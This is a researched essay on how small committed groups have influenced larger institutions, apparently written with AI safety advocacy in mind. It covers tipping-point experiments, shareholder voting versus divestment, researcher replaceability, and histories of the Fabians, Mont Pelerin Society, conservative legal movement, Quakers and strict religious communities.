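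In *Evolution of Opinions on Social Networks*, Xie, Emenheiser and colleagues (2012) gave the majority some members who would never change their minds either. A minority could still take over quickly, but it needed more people and could no longer convert everyone. In a conference abstract of this work, Sreenivasan, Xie and colleagues report that neither opinion keeps a lasting majority when the two committed groups are equal in size and each exceeds about 16.2% of the population. An industry that can pay people to defend it, as the backers of Leading the Future do, is likely to have committed supporters of its own.

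Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested the idea on real people. They recruited 194 participants online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, participants met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if both typed the same name and lost some if they did not. Participants saw only their partner's choice and did not know how big the group was. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then brought in confederates who always used a different name.

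In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, the new name failed, and on average only 6% of the other participants were using it by the last round. In the five groups where confederates made up 25% or more, most of the others adopted it, and at 31% everyone did. The largest minority that failed was 21%. One pair of groups differed by a single confederate, and the new name succeeded only in the group with the extra one.

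A quarter of the population can get the rest to switch to a new name because people judge by their recent encounters, which vary by luck. In the researchers' model, each participant remembers about the last twelve partners and chooses the name that would have matched most often. As a rough illustration, if 15% of possible partners use the new name, the chance that at least seven of the last twelve used it is about 1 in 1,500. If 25% do, the chance is about 1 in 70. Each person who switches adds to the number of partners using the new name, which makes the next switch more likely.

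This experiment is better evidence than the 2011 model because real people made the choices. Centola and colleagues said their results did not agree with a threshold of 10%. But they tested only ten groups, and they stressed that 25% is not a universal figure. In their own model, the threshold is higher when people have longer memories.

It is also unclear which population to count. By the estimate given earlier, about 1,100 people work at AI safety organisations. They would make up a quarter of a population of 4,400, but far more people than that work on AI. A minority might be large enough to change habits in one research team but far too small to affect the company that employs the team.

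### Why giving up revenue is different from agreeing on a name

Participants in the naming experiment had no reason to prefer one name to another and only wanted to match their partners. Once enough people used the new name, participants could match more often by switching to it, so the confederates did not have to persuade anyone to make a sacrifice.

A company that delays a profitable product makes a sacrifice, which may not get any smaller as other companies join in. Suppose four companies are each about to release an AI model, and each would lose $1 billion by waiting six months. If three of them wait, the fourth still gains $1 billion by going ahead, and it may gain more because it would be the only seller of the new technology. There is no tipping point at which selfish companies start to wait voluntarily. To create one, somebody has to change the payoffs, for example with a law that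 fines whoever goes first or an agreement that each company will wait only if the others do.

Some of what AI companies do is closer to agreeing on a name. They may not care much which format they use for a safety report, and outsiders can compare reports more easily if everyone uses the same one. Researchers may pick up habits from colleagues, such as publishing a certain kind of test, because they would look careless otherwise. A committed minority could plausibly change conventions like these, but even if it did, we still wouldn't know whether it could get a company to cancel a product.

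### Selling shares, boycotting and voting

Investors and customers have some power over a company's revenue. *Exit versus Voice* (2022), by Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, compares two ways of using it, with terms taken from Hirschman. In the paper's model, exit means selling a company's shares or refusing to buy its products, while voice means keeping the shares and voting on what the company does.

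In the model, companies can use a dirty production method that harms other people or a clean one that costs more. Managers choose whichever makes the company worth more. Some investors and customers are selfish, and the rest are "socially responsible", meaning they give some weight to how their decisions affect everybody else.

When socially responsible investors sell their shares in a dirty company, the price falls, and investors who do not mind the harm buy them. Their buying doesn't fully restore the price, because holding more of one company exposes them to more risk and they want a discount for that. But the managers will switch to clean production only if the remaining discount is larger than the cost of switching. Boycotts have the same problem. If some customers stop buying, the product gets cheaper and others buy more of it. In both cases the people who leave make a personal sacrifice,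 which partly benefits those who care least by lowering the price they pay.

Voting avoids this offset, and it can work even if shareholders care only slightly about other people. Suppose clean production would cost a company $100 million and prevent $150 million of harm to the public. A shareholder who owns a millionth of the company would lose $100 if it switched, while everyone else, including the other shareholders, would gain about $50 million on balance. If she values a dollar for other people as much as a tenth of a cent for herself, that gain is worth $50,000 to her, so she should support the change if she votes as if her vote will decide the matter. She would probably refuse to pay for the whole change herself, but a vote makes all the shareholders share the cost.

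The proposal passes only if people who think this way hold most of the votes. If the majority are slightly altruistic, voting leads to the best outcome for society in the model, while exit usually falls short. If the majority are selfish, they vote the proposal down, and exit becomes more effective than voting, although it also generally falls short of the best outcome. A small movement is in this second position, so the model's support for voting is of little use to it unless it can first persuade many other shareholders, who would also have to agree on how large the harm is. Even a majority of investors may not be enough at companies such as Alphabet and Meta, whose founders hold special shares with extra votes.

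Even when exit is the better choice for a small minority, it may achieve almost nothing. In *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021), Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated how much divestment raises a company's cost of capital, which is the return it must offer investors to raise money. The effect depends on how much of the market's wealth belongs to investors who refuse to hold the shares, how large the targeted companies are as a share of the market, and how closely their returns follow those of other companies. The last factor matters because other investors can easily absorb shares that behave much like the rest of the market.

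Berk and van Binsbergen estimated that the amount of ethical investing at the time raised the return investors required from shunned companies by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. For a company with $10 billion of capital, that is less than $1 million a year, which is unlikely to change any decision about what to build. They concluded that investors who want to change companies should hold shares and use their votes. The estimate covers shares traded on a large public market. A young company that depends on a few backers could find it much harder to replace one who left, and divestment might also embarrass a company without affecting its finances.

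### When the refusers can be replaced

Researchers who refuse to work at a laboratory face the same problem as investors who sell their shares, since somebody else may take their place. **Replaceability** is the degree to which somebody else does the work of a person who leaves or refuses a job. Money is highly replaceable because one investor's dollar is as good as another's. Skilled researchers are less replaceable, but the effect of their refusal depends greatly on how much less.

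In this example, a laboratory has 100 equally good researchers, 20 of whom worry seriously about safety. Ten of those 20 refuse to keep working there. The table compares what happens if the laboratory finds equally good replacements for nine of them or for only two, assuming that none of the newcomers shares their worry. All the numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

| | Before the refusal | Nine replaced | Two replaced |
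|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 100 | 99 | 92 |
| Research capacity lost | none | 1% | 8% |
| Researchers worried about safety | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Worried researchers as a share of staff | 20% | about 10% | about 11% |

When ten people refuse to work at the laboratory, its capacity falls by 1% if nine of them are replaced and by 8% if only two are. In both cases, the refusals roughly halve the share of staff who worry about safety, so the refusers' side loses about half of its presence in the laboratory even when capacity falls by only 1%.

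Several things would change these figures. Replacing an experienced researcher takes time, so the loss is greater in the first few months than later. The laboratory may have to offer higher pay to fill the posts, which adds to its costs even if it ends up with as many staff as before. Refusal has more effect if it spreads to potential applicants, because the laboratory then has fewer good candidates. If the ten join a competitor, the industry as a whole may lose nothing.

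The refusals could also make some of the remaining staff worried about safety. If nine refusers are replaced, 89 of the laboratory's 99 researchers are not worried. Ten of them would have to become worried to bring the worried share back to about 20%. That is about one for each refusal, which is unlikely without a public explanation.

The effect of leaving also depends on how much influence the worried researchers had before anyone left. If managers had been listening to the 20, losing half of them could lead to worse decisions about safety, which might easily outweigh a 1% reduction in capacity. The ten who left gave up very little influence if managers had been ignoring all 20.

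## When has persuading elites worked?

Movements that set out to win over governments have needed decades, though a minority in an experiment can win over a group in an afternoon. Historians still disagree about how much of the change was due to these movements. The best-known examples are the Fabian Society, which spread socialism among British politicians; the Mont Pelerin Society, which promoted free markets; and the lawyers who made American courts more conservative. All of them started with a few people whose views most educated people ignored or disliked.

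### The Fabian Society

On 4 January 1884 about fifteen people met in the London lodgings of Edward Pease, a young member of the Stock Exchange. Their circle had spent the autumn discussing how to live a better life and whether to found a commune, but some of them had become more interested in economics. They voted to start a society that would help to reconstruct the social order, and named it the Fabian Society after Fabius, a Roman general who wore down Hannibal by delaying. They collected 13 shillings and 9 pence for expenses. Others in the circle formed the Fellowship of the New Life, which aimed at "the cultivation of a perfect character in each and all". The Fellowship had 115 members in 1896 and dissolved two years later.

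The Fabian Society was also small, with 173 members in 1890, about 800 in 1900 and some 2,800 at its peak in 1913. Slate Star Codex's *OT101* (2018), which includes a review of Pease's history of the Society, gives the Society's 1886 budget as £35. But its early members included Bernard Shaw, not yet famous as a playwright, and Sidney Webb, a Colonial Office clerk who was good at turning statistics into arguments. Pease thought the Society succeeded mainly because it was lucky enough to attract such people.

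The Fabian Society's method was **permeation**, its name for spreading its ideas through existing parties and offices instead of founding a rival party. Shaw later gave an example. Webb wrote out a list of reforms as resolutions, and Shaw, who had talked his way onto the committee of a local Liberal association, proposed them at a meeting of fewer than twenty people, skipping most of the pages as he read them out. The local parliamentary candidate seconded them. That night the Fabians gave a newspaper a report of the admirable speech the candidate had supposedly made. The next day the candidate found his club in an uproar and decided to stand by the speech. Shaw regarded this as the launch of the social reform programme that the National Liberal Federation adopted at Newcastle in 1891, though he may have embellished the story.

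Most permeation was duller work, such as research, publishing and lecturing. Webb and his colleagues collected figures on wealth and poverty from obscure official records, and the members had to approve each pamphlet at a meeting before it was published. In 1891–92 the Society distributed about 378,000 tracts, most of them short leaflets, and its members gave more than 3,300 lectures. The Society also tried to influence particular votes. In 1891 it sent every MP a leaflet against a Liberal proposal to let leaseholders buy the land under their houses, a few hours before Parliament debated it. Several Radicals unexpectedly opposed the bill, which failed by 13 votes. Slate Star Codex also says that veterans looked for able newcomers and persuaded them to stand for school boards and local councils, where they could learn how politics worked.

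In 1894 Henry Hutchinson, a retired magistrates' clerk whom Webb hardly knew, left between £9,000 and £10,000 to a group of trustees that Webb led. They used part of it to start the London School of Economics, where officials could study how governments and industries worked. They did not try to keep control of the school, because they reasoned that honest research would confirm their theories if those theories were right.

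The leading Fabians disagreed about what permeation was for. According to *Varieties of Permeation*, a study of Shaw's and Webb's strategies, Shaw preferred a separate socialist party but for many years thought it impossible. He saw permeation as a way to lure Radicals away from the Liberals. In 1893 he and Webb publicly attacked the Liberal government and urged the trade unions to pay for fifty of their own candidates. In 1900 the unions and the socialist societies formed the body that became the Labour Party. Seven of the twelve members of its committee were trade unionists and one was a Fabian, according to Spartacus Educational's *Edward Pease*. Some Fabians had so little faith in the new body that Pease paid the Society's affiliation dues himself.

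Many of the reforms in the Fabian Society's 1887 programme eventually happened. Parliament began paying its members in 1911, gave women the vote on the same terms as men in 1928 and nationalised the railways in 1948. The eight-hour day, which the Fabians also demanded, became common in Britain, but no general law ever required it.

But many other people wanted these reforms, and Slate Star Codex raises the possibility that the Fabians had backed causes that were going to succeed anyway. John Stuart Mill proposed in Parliament that women should have the vote in 1867, when Webb was a small child, and town councils had been taking over gas and water supplies for decades. Pease himself wrote that the Society had mostly explained and justified changes that began elsewhere. The historians A. M. McBriar and Eric Hobsbawm, who examined its record in the 1960s, concluded that it had much less influence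 on national politics than its admirers claimed. Hobsbawm thought the Fabians, as salaried professionals with unusual views, stood outside the main traditions of both liberal and labour politics.

The sceptics can point to the National Insurance Act of 1911, one of the foundations of the British welfare state, which insured workers against sickness and some of them against unemployment. Webb and his wife Beatrice had spent two years campaigning for a different scheme, which the government did not adopt. The Society then campaigned against the bill and lost.

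Fabian influence is easier to trace where a Fabian was in charge. For eight years Webb chaired the board that ran London's technical education, and he used the position to help working people reach secondary schools and universities. He also drafted much of the Labour Party's 1918 constitution, which committed the party to common ownership of industry.

### The Mont Pelerin Society

Friedrich Hayek, a professor at the London School of Economics in the 1930s and 1940s, thought the socialists had won by converting intellectuals, and he wanted to copy their method. In 1944 he published *The Road to Serfdom*, which warned that government control of the economy leads to tyranny. Three years later he invited 36 scholars, mostly economists, to the Swiss resort that gave the Mont Pelerin Society its name.

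Supporters of free markets had few friends in universities or government at the time. Ralph Harris, who later ran a think tank for the movement, remembered being part of "a scorned, dismissed, heretical minority". Kerry Vaughan, who studied the movement for lessons for effective altruists, notes that some of its thinkers could not get permanent university posts, and that an outside foundation paid Hayek's salary when he moved to Chicago in 1950.

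The Society held private discussions and left publicity to others. Antony Fisher read a shortened version of Hayek's book in *Reader's Digest* and asked him whether he should go into politics. Hayek told him to reach the teachers and writers first, because politicians would follow them. Fisher used money he made from chicken farming to found the Institute of Economic Affairs in 1955. He appointed Harris to run it, and Harris and the editor Arthur Seldon published short works by economists for journalists, students and politicians. By 1987 the institute had produced more than 300 publications and had 250 major corporate supporters. Fisher also set up an organisation that helped create 36 similar institutes in 18 countries.

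According to someone who worked with her, Margaret Thatcher took a book by Hayek out of her briefcase at a Conservative policy meeting in the late 1970s and told her colleagues, "This is what we believe". She became prime minister in 1979, 32 years after the movement's first meeting, and Ronald Reagan won the American presidency a year later. Vaughan takes much of this history from the movement's own publications, and warns that successful movements tend to rewrite their past.

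Sceptics give more credit to the economic crises of the 1970s. Most governments had followed a version of John Maynard Keynes's economics, which held that a government could reduce inflation by accepting more unemployment, or the reverse. In the 1970s both rose. The United States also stopped exchanging dollars for gold in 1971, which ended the international currency system set up after the Second World War.

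Politicians with no connection to the Mont Pelerin Society then changed course. In 1976 James Callaghan, a Labour prime minister, told his party that a country could no longer spend its way out of a recession. In 1979 Jimmy Carter, a Democratic president, appointed Paul Volcker to run the US central bank, where he fought inflation by restricting the money supply. Governments would probably have moved some way in this direction without Thatcher or Reagan.

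But politicians in a crisis still have to get their ideas from somewhere. The passage in Callaghan's speech came from his son-in-law Peter Jay, an economic journalist who had taken an interest in Milton Friedman's ideas. Jay was the sort of person Hayek had wanted to reach. After the financial crisis of 2008, by contrast, many people blamed free-market policies, but Luke Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, observes that no rival system was ready to replace them, and they survived. Muehlhauser wrote these case studies for Open Philanthropy, which wanted lessons for the new field of AI risk.

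Muehlhauser suspects that business mattered most. Large companies and wealthy people could expect to benefit from free-market policies and were unusually well placed to promote them. They were already rich in the 1950s, so their wealth cannot explain the timing of the change. But they spent much more aggressively from the 1970s onwards, which was also when the crisis came and the movement had a generation of trained economists. One history cannot show which factor mattered most. If Muehlhauser is right about business, a movement whose proposals would cost rich companies money should not expect the same method to work as well.

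### The conservative legal movement

American conservatives in the 1970s could win elections and still lose in court, because liberals dominated law schools, legal charities and much of the profession. Muehlhauser bases his account of their response on *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008) by the political scientist Steven Teles. He spent less than ten hours on the subject, but found that the other sources he consulted mostly agreed with Teles.

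The earliest success was law and economics, a field that studies legal rules by asking what incentives they create. It developed at the University of Chicago from the 1940s, partly because Hayek had arranged foundation funding for a post there for Aaron Director, one of the field's founders. Ambitious academics could make plenty of easy discoveries in it. Douglas Baird, later dean of the Chicago law school, said he got tenure for pointing out to bankruptcy lawyers that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow.

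Henry Manne, a law professor with a talent for raising money, took these ideas to people with power by running economics courses of several weeks for law professors and then for federal judges. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended one, including the future Supreme Court justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Clarence Thomas. Teles thinks judges came because the teaching was stimulating, and that the friendships and professional networks were a by-product. The John M. Olin Foundation later paid for centres at elite law schools, which put pressure on other schools to keep up. Foundations spent relatively little to change how a profession thinks. Between 1985 and 1989, Olin and other conservative foundations spent at least $4.45 million on the field.

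When conservatives first tried to copy liberal legal charities, it went badly. They set up regional law firms that relied on support from local businessmen, who abandoned free-market principles whenever government intervention helped their own companies. In 1980 Michael Horowitz criticised almost the whole effort in a report for one of the movement's main funders. He recommended that conservatives organise around issues, move closer to Washington, depend less on business and compete for the best law students by making a moral case. Several foundations changed what they funded as a result. The newer firms won important Supreme Court cases, which the older ones had rarely done.

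In 1982 conservative students who felt out of place at liberal law schools started the Federalist Society. It mainly organised talks and debates, which recruited members, gave them practice in defending their views, and made conservative legal ideas less embarrassing to hold. Republican officials choosing judges and government lawyers could also use these events to find out which lawyers were capable and what they believed.

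Even if Republican presidents would have chosen conservative judges without the Federalist Society, better information about candidates probably made a difference. In 1992, when Republican presidents had appointed eight of the nine Supreme Court justices, the Court still upheld the constitutional right to abortion. It abolished that right in 2022 with the votes of three justices whom Donald Trump had picked from lists that Leonard Leo, a leading figure in the Society, helped to compile. The reversal also required decades of campaigning by opponents of abortion, a Republican Senate that refused to consider Barack Obama's last nominee, and three vacancies in four years.

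### How cryonics and nanotechnology antagonised the experts

Muehlhauser also studied the movements for cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, which mostly failed to win acceptance for their technologies. Advocates of cryonics freeze people who have just died, hoping that future doctors can revive them. Companies had preserved only about 250 people in the half century after the practice began in the 1960s. Eric Drexler proposed molecular nanotechnology, in which tiny machines would build almost anything by placing individual atoms. When the US government expanded its support for nanotechnology in 2003, it largely excluded Drexler and concentrated on more feasible work in chemistry and materials science.

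Cryonicists needed help from cryobiologists, who study living things at low temperatures, and Drexler, who promoted nanotechnology, needed help from chemists. But advocates in both fields addressed the general public before they had done much technical work, and they wrote dismissively about the scientists who knew most about the subject. The scientists resented that unproven ideas got more attention than their own research. Some also believed, wrongly, that the attention had brought in a lot of money.

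According to a history by the cryonicist Mike Darwin, cryobiologists then called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. The cryobiologists also changed the rules of their professional societies to keep cryonicists out, and threatened to boycott the only company that supplied suitable storage vessels, so the cryonicists had to build their own. Muehlhauser warns that Darwin's account may be biased.

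It is also possible that manners had little to do with it. Nobody has revived a frozen person or built one of Drexler's machines, and scientists may have rejected both ideas because they thought neither would work. Muehlhauser is very uncertain whether the quarrels made much difference. He has evidence that the advocates made enemies of the people whose help they needed, but we can't tell from it whether politer advocates would have succeeded.

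Another of his cases suggests that a movement can annoy one group of experts and still succeed if it persuades someone with more authority. In the 1960s and 1970s philosophers, theologians and others began to work on the ethics of medicine, which American doctors had neglected. Many doctors resented them, but judges and government commissions needed advice about new technologies and research scandals, and the "bioethicists" were ready to give it. In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required students to take a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools did. Muehlhauser estimates that foundations and other early funders spent only $10–20 million on the field up to the end of the 1970s. By contrast, no court or ministry urgently needed advice about cryonics.

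### What the successes have in common

All three successful movements spent decades on work that produced few immediate results, which they could do because some of their supporters did not demand quick proof. Teles found that conservative foundations relied on their own judgement of the people they funded and accepted goals that were hard to measure. Funders who work this way can also keep a useless project going for years. Horowitz's report helped to prevent that in the legal movement by showing funders plainly which of their projects were failing.

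These movements trained people as well as publishing ideas. A minister who accepts a new theory still needs officials who can turn it into rules, and a president needs judges who will apply it without supervision. Fabian councillors, Chicago economists and Federalist Society members did this work. Hutchinson's bequest to the Fabians probably had more effect through the London School of Economics than it would have had if they had spent it all on leaflets.

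Some powerful people stood to gain from each movement's success. Liberal politicians wanted working-class votes, companies wanted lower taxes and less regulation, and Republicans wanted reliable judges. Ambitious academics such as Baird also gained. Environmentalism shows that a movement can win major laws without rich beneficiaries, since many of its demands in the 1960s and 1970s obstructed business. But Muehlhauser found that it grew through many small supporters and relied much less on a few funders with a plan.

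Each movement needed a moment when the powerful had to make a decision and its own people were ready with a proposal or a candidate. A crisis was less essential, and its role was clearest for the free-market Mont Pelerin Society. The Fabians benefited from two world wars, which weakened resistance to a larger state, but the payment of MPs came before both. The legal movement did not need an economic collapse, because judges retire or die and somebody has to replace them.

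### What the persuaders gave up

The Fabians kept their access partly by staying silent on questions that divided them. When Britain went to war with the Boer republics of South Africa in 1899, many members wanted the Society to condemn the war as imperialism. Its leaders held a postal vote on whether to make any statement, and the members rejected one by 259 votes to 217. About fifteen people resigned, among them Ramsay MacDonald, who became the first Labour prime minister, and Emmeline Pankhurst, who later led the suffragettes. Pease believed that taking a position would have destroyed the Society, and he may have been right, but staying silent lost it two members who became effective politicians.

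The conservative legal movement gave up some of its original beliefs. In the 1970s many conservatives complained that judges had too much power and said they should defer to elected legislatures. By the time the movement had its own judges, it had largely replaced this principle with the view that judges should apply the original meaning of the Constitution, even if this meant striking down laws. Teles credits the change to decades of serious debate, but it also suited a movement that was starting to win in court.

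Free-market economists compromised more seriously over whom they worked with. In Chile, a group trained at the University of Chicago got the chance to remake the economy because the army had overthrown an elected government in 1973. They carried out many of the reforms they wanted, but for a dictatorship that tortured and killed its opponents. The movement's ideas had also changed since 1938, when some of its future leaders met in Paris and looked for a middle way between socialism and the unrestrained markets of the nineteenth century. Vaughan thinks that once socialism was in retreat, an excessive faith in markets went unchecked and may have contributed to the crash of 2008.

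The Fabians' largest sacrifice was their main aim, community ownership of land and industry. The proposals politicians would accept were for school meals, pensions and fairer wages. Pease admitted in 1916 that private ownership flourished almost as vigorously as it had thirty years earlier. Labour governments later nationalised several industries, including the railways, but Conservative governments sold most of them to private owners in the 1980s and 1990s.

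## When has withdrawing from power worked?

The Fabians and the free-market economists made compromises to keep their access to governments. The Quakers of Pennsylvania did the same for about seventy years, and then many of them gave up office rather than compromise further. The Quakers, or Society of Friends, are a Christian sect that began in England around 1650. They believe God can speak directly to anyone, and traditionally they refuse to fight or to swear oaths. They are a useful case because they were a small group that tried each of the main strategies at different times.

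The Quakers began by trying to persuade the powerful. Tolles (1956), in *Quakerism and Politics*, describes a meeting in 1656 at which their founder, George Fox, told Oliver Cromwell, the ruler of England, to lay down his crown at the feet of Jesus. Cromwell argued with him about theology and stayed in power. From about 1675 the Quakers made a much narrower request, asking Parliament to end religious persecution. They tried to influence elections, rented a room in a coffee house near Parliament and lobbied its members so persistently that critics complained. Parliament passed a Toleration Act in 1689, and by 1722 it had let Quakers make a simple affirmation instead of an oath. Other Protestant dissenters also wanted toleration, but the Quakers did better with a specific request than with a demand that the government stop using force.

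### Leaving the Pennsylvania Assembly

William Penn, a Quaker, founded Pennsylvania in 1682, and Quakers controlled its elected Assembly until 1756. Britain expected its colonies to help pay for its wars. The Quaker legislators feared losing the colony if they refused, so they voted money "for the Queen's use" and said that what she did with it was her business. In the 1740s they granted £4,000 for bread, beef, pork, flour, wheat and "other grains", and none is known to have objected when the governor took "other grains" to mean gunpowder. Tolles, himself a Quaker, did not blame them, because he thought these evasions had preserved an unusually free and peaceful society.

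By the 1740s immigration had reduced the Quakers to about 30% of Pennsylvanians, according to Macmillan's *Religion and Politics*, and they stayed in power by allying with German pacifists. In 1755, Delaware and Shawnee warriors who had lost land to the colony began attacking its frontier settlements. In April 1756 the governor declared war on the Delawares and offered bounties for scalps. Six Quakers resigned from the Assembly in June, and several others declined to stand again or gave up their seats after the October election.

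Accounts differ on how large this withdrawal was. Tolles writes that most of the Quaker legislators stepped down, while Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, the Quakers' governing body in the region, says in its own history that "a few Friends" did. Some stayed, including the Assembly's speaker, Isaac Norris, but Quakers never had a majority again. The decision was also not entirely voluntary. Politicians in London were considering an oath that would have shut Quakers out of the Assembly, and English Quakers prevented this by promising to persuade Quaker legislators to step down during the war.

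The Quakers who left office stayed active in public life. In 1756 Quakers founded the Friendly Association for Regaining and Preserving Peace with the Indians, described in an ABC-CLIO reference work as an "extralegal means for mediation". The Association paid for gifts, sent observers to treaty talks and helped the Delawares argue that Penn's sons had cheated them of land. A treaty in October 1758 ended most of the fighting with the Delawares. The British general in the region also wanted peace, so the Quakers deserve only part of the credit, but they may have done more for it as private citizens than they could have in the Assembly.

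### How the Quakers gave up slavery

The war strengthened reformers who thought wealth and office had corrupted the sect. Some Quakers took the colony's defeats as God's judgment. The reformers began to enforce old rules on conduct, especially the rule against marrying outsiders, and by 1775 they had expelled more than one in five members.

They also turned against slavery, which some Quakers had long opposed with little success. Four men in Germantown wrote a protest in 1688, and the Yearly Meeting declined to act on it. At the Yearly Meeting in 1738, Benjamin Lay ran a sword through a hollow book that hid a bladder of red juice, splashing the slaveholders sitting near him. Many leading Quakers owned slaves at the time, and they threw him out and disowned him.

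John Woolman, a New Jersey tailor, opposed slavery just as strongly but was much gentler. As a young clerk he had written a bill of sale for an enslaved woman because his employer told him to, and he regretted it for the rest of his life. He later refused to write wills that left slaves to heirs. He visited slaveholders at home, talked to them privately and insisted on paying the enslaved people who served him. Anthony Benezet, a Philadelphia schoolteacher, taught Black pupils and turned travellers' reports of the slave trade into pamphlets.

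In 1758 Philadelphia Yearly Meeting barred members from its business meetings if they bought or sold slaves, and refused their donations. It also sent Woolman and others to visit slaveholders. In 1774 it told local meetings to disown anyone who bought or sold a slave, and in 1776 it extended this to owners who refused to free the people they held.

This order helped the reformers, because the 1758 rule removed active slave traders from the meetings that would decide on the later rules. In the naming experiments, a committed minority had to win over everyone else in a group with fixed membership. The Quaker reformers could also expel people who held out, which is much easier in a voluntary sect than in a country.

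### The return to Parliament

The Quakers' own reform did nothing for the tens of thousands of captives that British ships carried across the Atlantic each year. Benezet understood this and sent his pamphlets to clergymen and politicians outside the sect. He also lobbied Pennsylvania's legislators, who passed a law for gradual abolition in 1780, when Quakers no longer controlled the Assembly. The law freed only children born after it passed, and only when they reached 28.

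In 1783 English Quakers petitioned Parliament to end the slave trade. Politicians received the petition politely and did nothing. Four years later twelve men formed a committee in London to campaign for the same thing. Nine were Quakers, including William Dillwyn, who had been Benezet's pupil. The other three were Anglicans, among them Granville Sharp, who became chairman, and Thomas Clarkson, who had read Benezet while writing a prize essay at Cambridge.

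The Quakers needed these allies because many people thought the sect peculiar and because its members could not sit in Parliament. Tolles notes that Joseph Pease became the first Quaker to sit there in 1833. Clarkson travelled to the slaving ports to collect evidence, and William Wilberforce, an Anglican, put the case in the House of Commons. The Quakers contributed money, a printer and a network of correspondents across the country. Only about 20,000 of the roughly nine million people in England and Wales were Quakers.

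The committee also used public pressure. In 1792 its supporters sent Parliament 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures, and many families stopped buying West Indian sugar. The Commons voted to end the slave trade by 1796, but the House of Lords delayed the measure. Then war with revolutionary France and a slave revolt in the French colony of Saint-Domingue made reform look dangerous, and the committee stopped meeting for several years.

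Parliamentary tactics revived the campaign. In 1806 James Stephen, a lawyer and an ally of Wilberforce, helped draft a bill that stopped British ships from supplying slaves to foreign colonies. The government could defend it as a way to hurt Britain's enemies, although it also ended a large part of the British slave trade. In 1807 the prime minister, Lord Grenville, backed a complete ban, and the Commons approved it by 283 votes to 16.

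Historians disagree about how much banning the slave trade cost Britain. Eric Williams argued in 1944 that abolition became possible because the sugar colonies were in decline. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the trade was still profitable and growing. If Drescher is right, the campaign defeated a strong commercial interest, which the Mont Pelerin Society did not have to do. But the ban left slavery in place until the 1830s, when Parliament abolished it in most of the empire and paid the owners £20 million.

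### Which steps needed withdrawal

Leaving the Assembly probably helped the reformers in Philadelphia. Politicians who needed votes and allies had less say in the sect afterwards, and meetings could expel prominent men without worrying about the next election. But leaving was not essential to reform. The Yearly Meeting published a warning against buying slaves in 1754, two years before the resignations, and English Quakers, who had no such offices to resign, decided in 1761 to disown slave traders.

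Rhode Island's Quakers acted against slaveholding while some of them were still active in politics. In 1773 they disowned Stephen Hopkins, who had been governor several times, because he would not free an enslaved woman. The next year Hopkins helped pass a law against importing slaves into the colony. These Quaker groups had different relations with government, but all were willing to lose rich and powerful members.

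Giving up slaves mattered more to the Quakers' later campaign against the slave trade than giving up office. They could hardly have asked Parliament to ban the trade if many of them were still slave traders, and they could point to their own members as proof that people could manage without slaves. But a ban required a law, so the campaign also needed people who could talk to ministers, organise petitions and win votes.

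Tolles believed that Quakers who keep their principles intact and those who compromise in office need each other, because the first group keeps the ideal alive and the second puts some of it into practice. He preferred a role between the two. His "divine lobbyist" holds no office but tells officials plainly what is right. Benezet came close to this role, which suited abolition because other people could cast the votes.

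### Why strict rules can strengthen a group

Work by the economist Laurence Iannaccone in the 1990s may explain how a sect could expel a fifth of its members and still have the energy for a long campaign. As *Why Strict Churches Thrive* (2014) summarises it, members produce worship together, so what each person gets out of it depends on how much the others put in. A church that asks for little attracts free riders, who enjoy the benefits without contributing much. Rules about dress, alcohol or marriage drive many of them away.

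An example with invented numbers shows how a burdensome rule can benefit the members who stay. A congregation has 50 committed members who each give it ten hours a week and 50 casual members who each give two. The average is six hours. Suppose belonging is worth one point to each member for every hour of that average, or 6 points. The congregation then bans friendships with outsiders. Committed members lose only 3 points, because most of their friends already belong, but casual members would lose 12, so they leave. The average contribution rises to ten hours, and belonging is now worth 10 minus 3, or 7 points, to the members who remain.

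Strictness can also keep members from leaving. *Strict vs. Lax Churches* (Everyday Sociology Blog, 2008) points out that people who have invested heavily in a church lose that investment if they leave.

But the congregation in the example has lost half its members. McBride (2014), in *Why Churches Need Free-riders*, argues that some casual attenders would have become committed later, so a church must tolerate some free riding to grow. Ultra-strict churches screen out everyone except their members' children. The British Quakers eventually reached a similar conclusion. By the 1850s they had shrunk to about 14,000, and in 1859 John Stephenson Rowntree won a prize for an essay that blamed much of the decline on disowning members who married outsiders. The sect soon relaxed the rule.

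The best-known evidence for strictness comes from nineteenth-century American communes. Wilson reports in *My Spiritual Journey Part 5* an early study by the anthropologist Richard Sosis in which religious communes lasted 25.3 years on average and secular ones 6.4. Communes based on the ideas of the socialists Robert Owen and Charles Fourier lasted only 2.1 and 3.2 years respectively.

*Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) examined the rules of 83 communes, such as bans on alcohol or private property. Religious communes that demanded more of their members tended to last longer, but stricter rules made no clear difference in secular communes. One possible reason is that members of a secular commune can drop a rule if they see no benefit from it. Members of a religious commune may believe that God requires the rule and will reward them after death, which a bad harvest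 does not disprove.

Modern communes provide weaker support. *Where Have All the Communes Gone* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) followed 454 communes, mostly from a directory published in 1995. By 2000, 86% of the religious communes still existed, compared with 78% of the others, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after controlling for size, age, land ownership and other factors. Communes that were larger, older or owned their land were more likely to survive. Two forms of strictness, entry fees and shared income, made no significant difference.

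This result does not refute the earlier studies. The full analysis covered only 233 communes and still gave the religious ones about 50% higher odds of survival, though that difference could easily be chance. Religious communes were also older on average, and if religion helps communes last, adjusting for age hides part of its effect. The directory also left out traditional monasteries and the colonies of the Hutterites, a strict Protestant sect, which are among the most durable communes. Still, Bader and colleagues show that owning a farm may matter as much to a commune's survival as its members' beliefs.

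### The Amish

The Amish are probably the most successful example of withdrawal in modern America, if success means survival. They are Protestants who live mainly in rural communities, travel by horse and buggy, and do without many modern technologies. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that 421,200 Amish lived in North America in June 2026, 32% more than in 2017. The population doubles about every 20 years.

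Almost none of this growth comes from converts. Amish couples have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of the children join the church as young adults, so every two parents produce more than four new members. The Amish fit McBride's description of an ultra-strict church, which recruits almost entirely from its own families.

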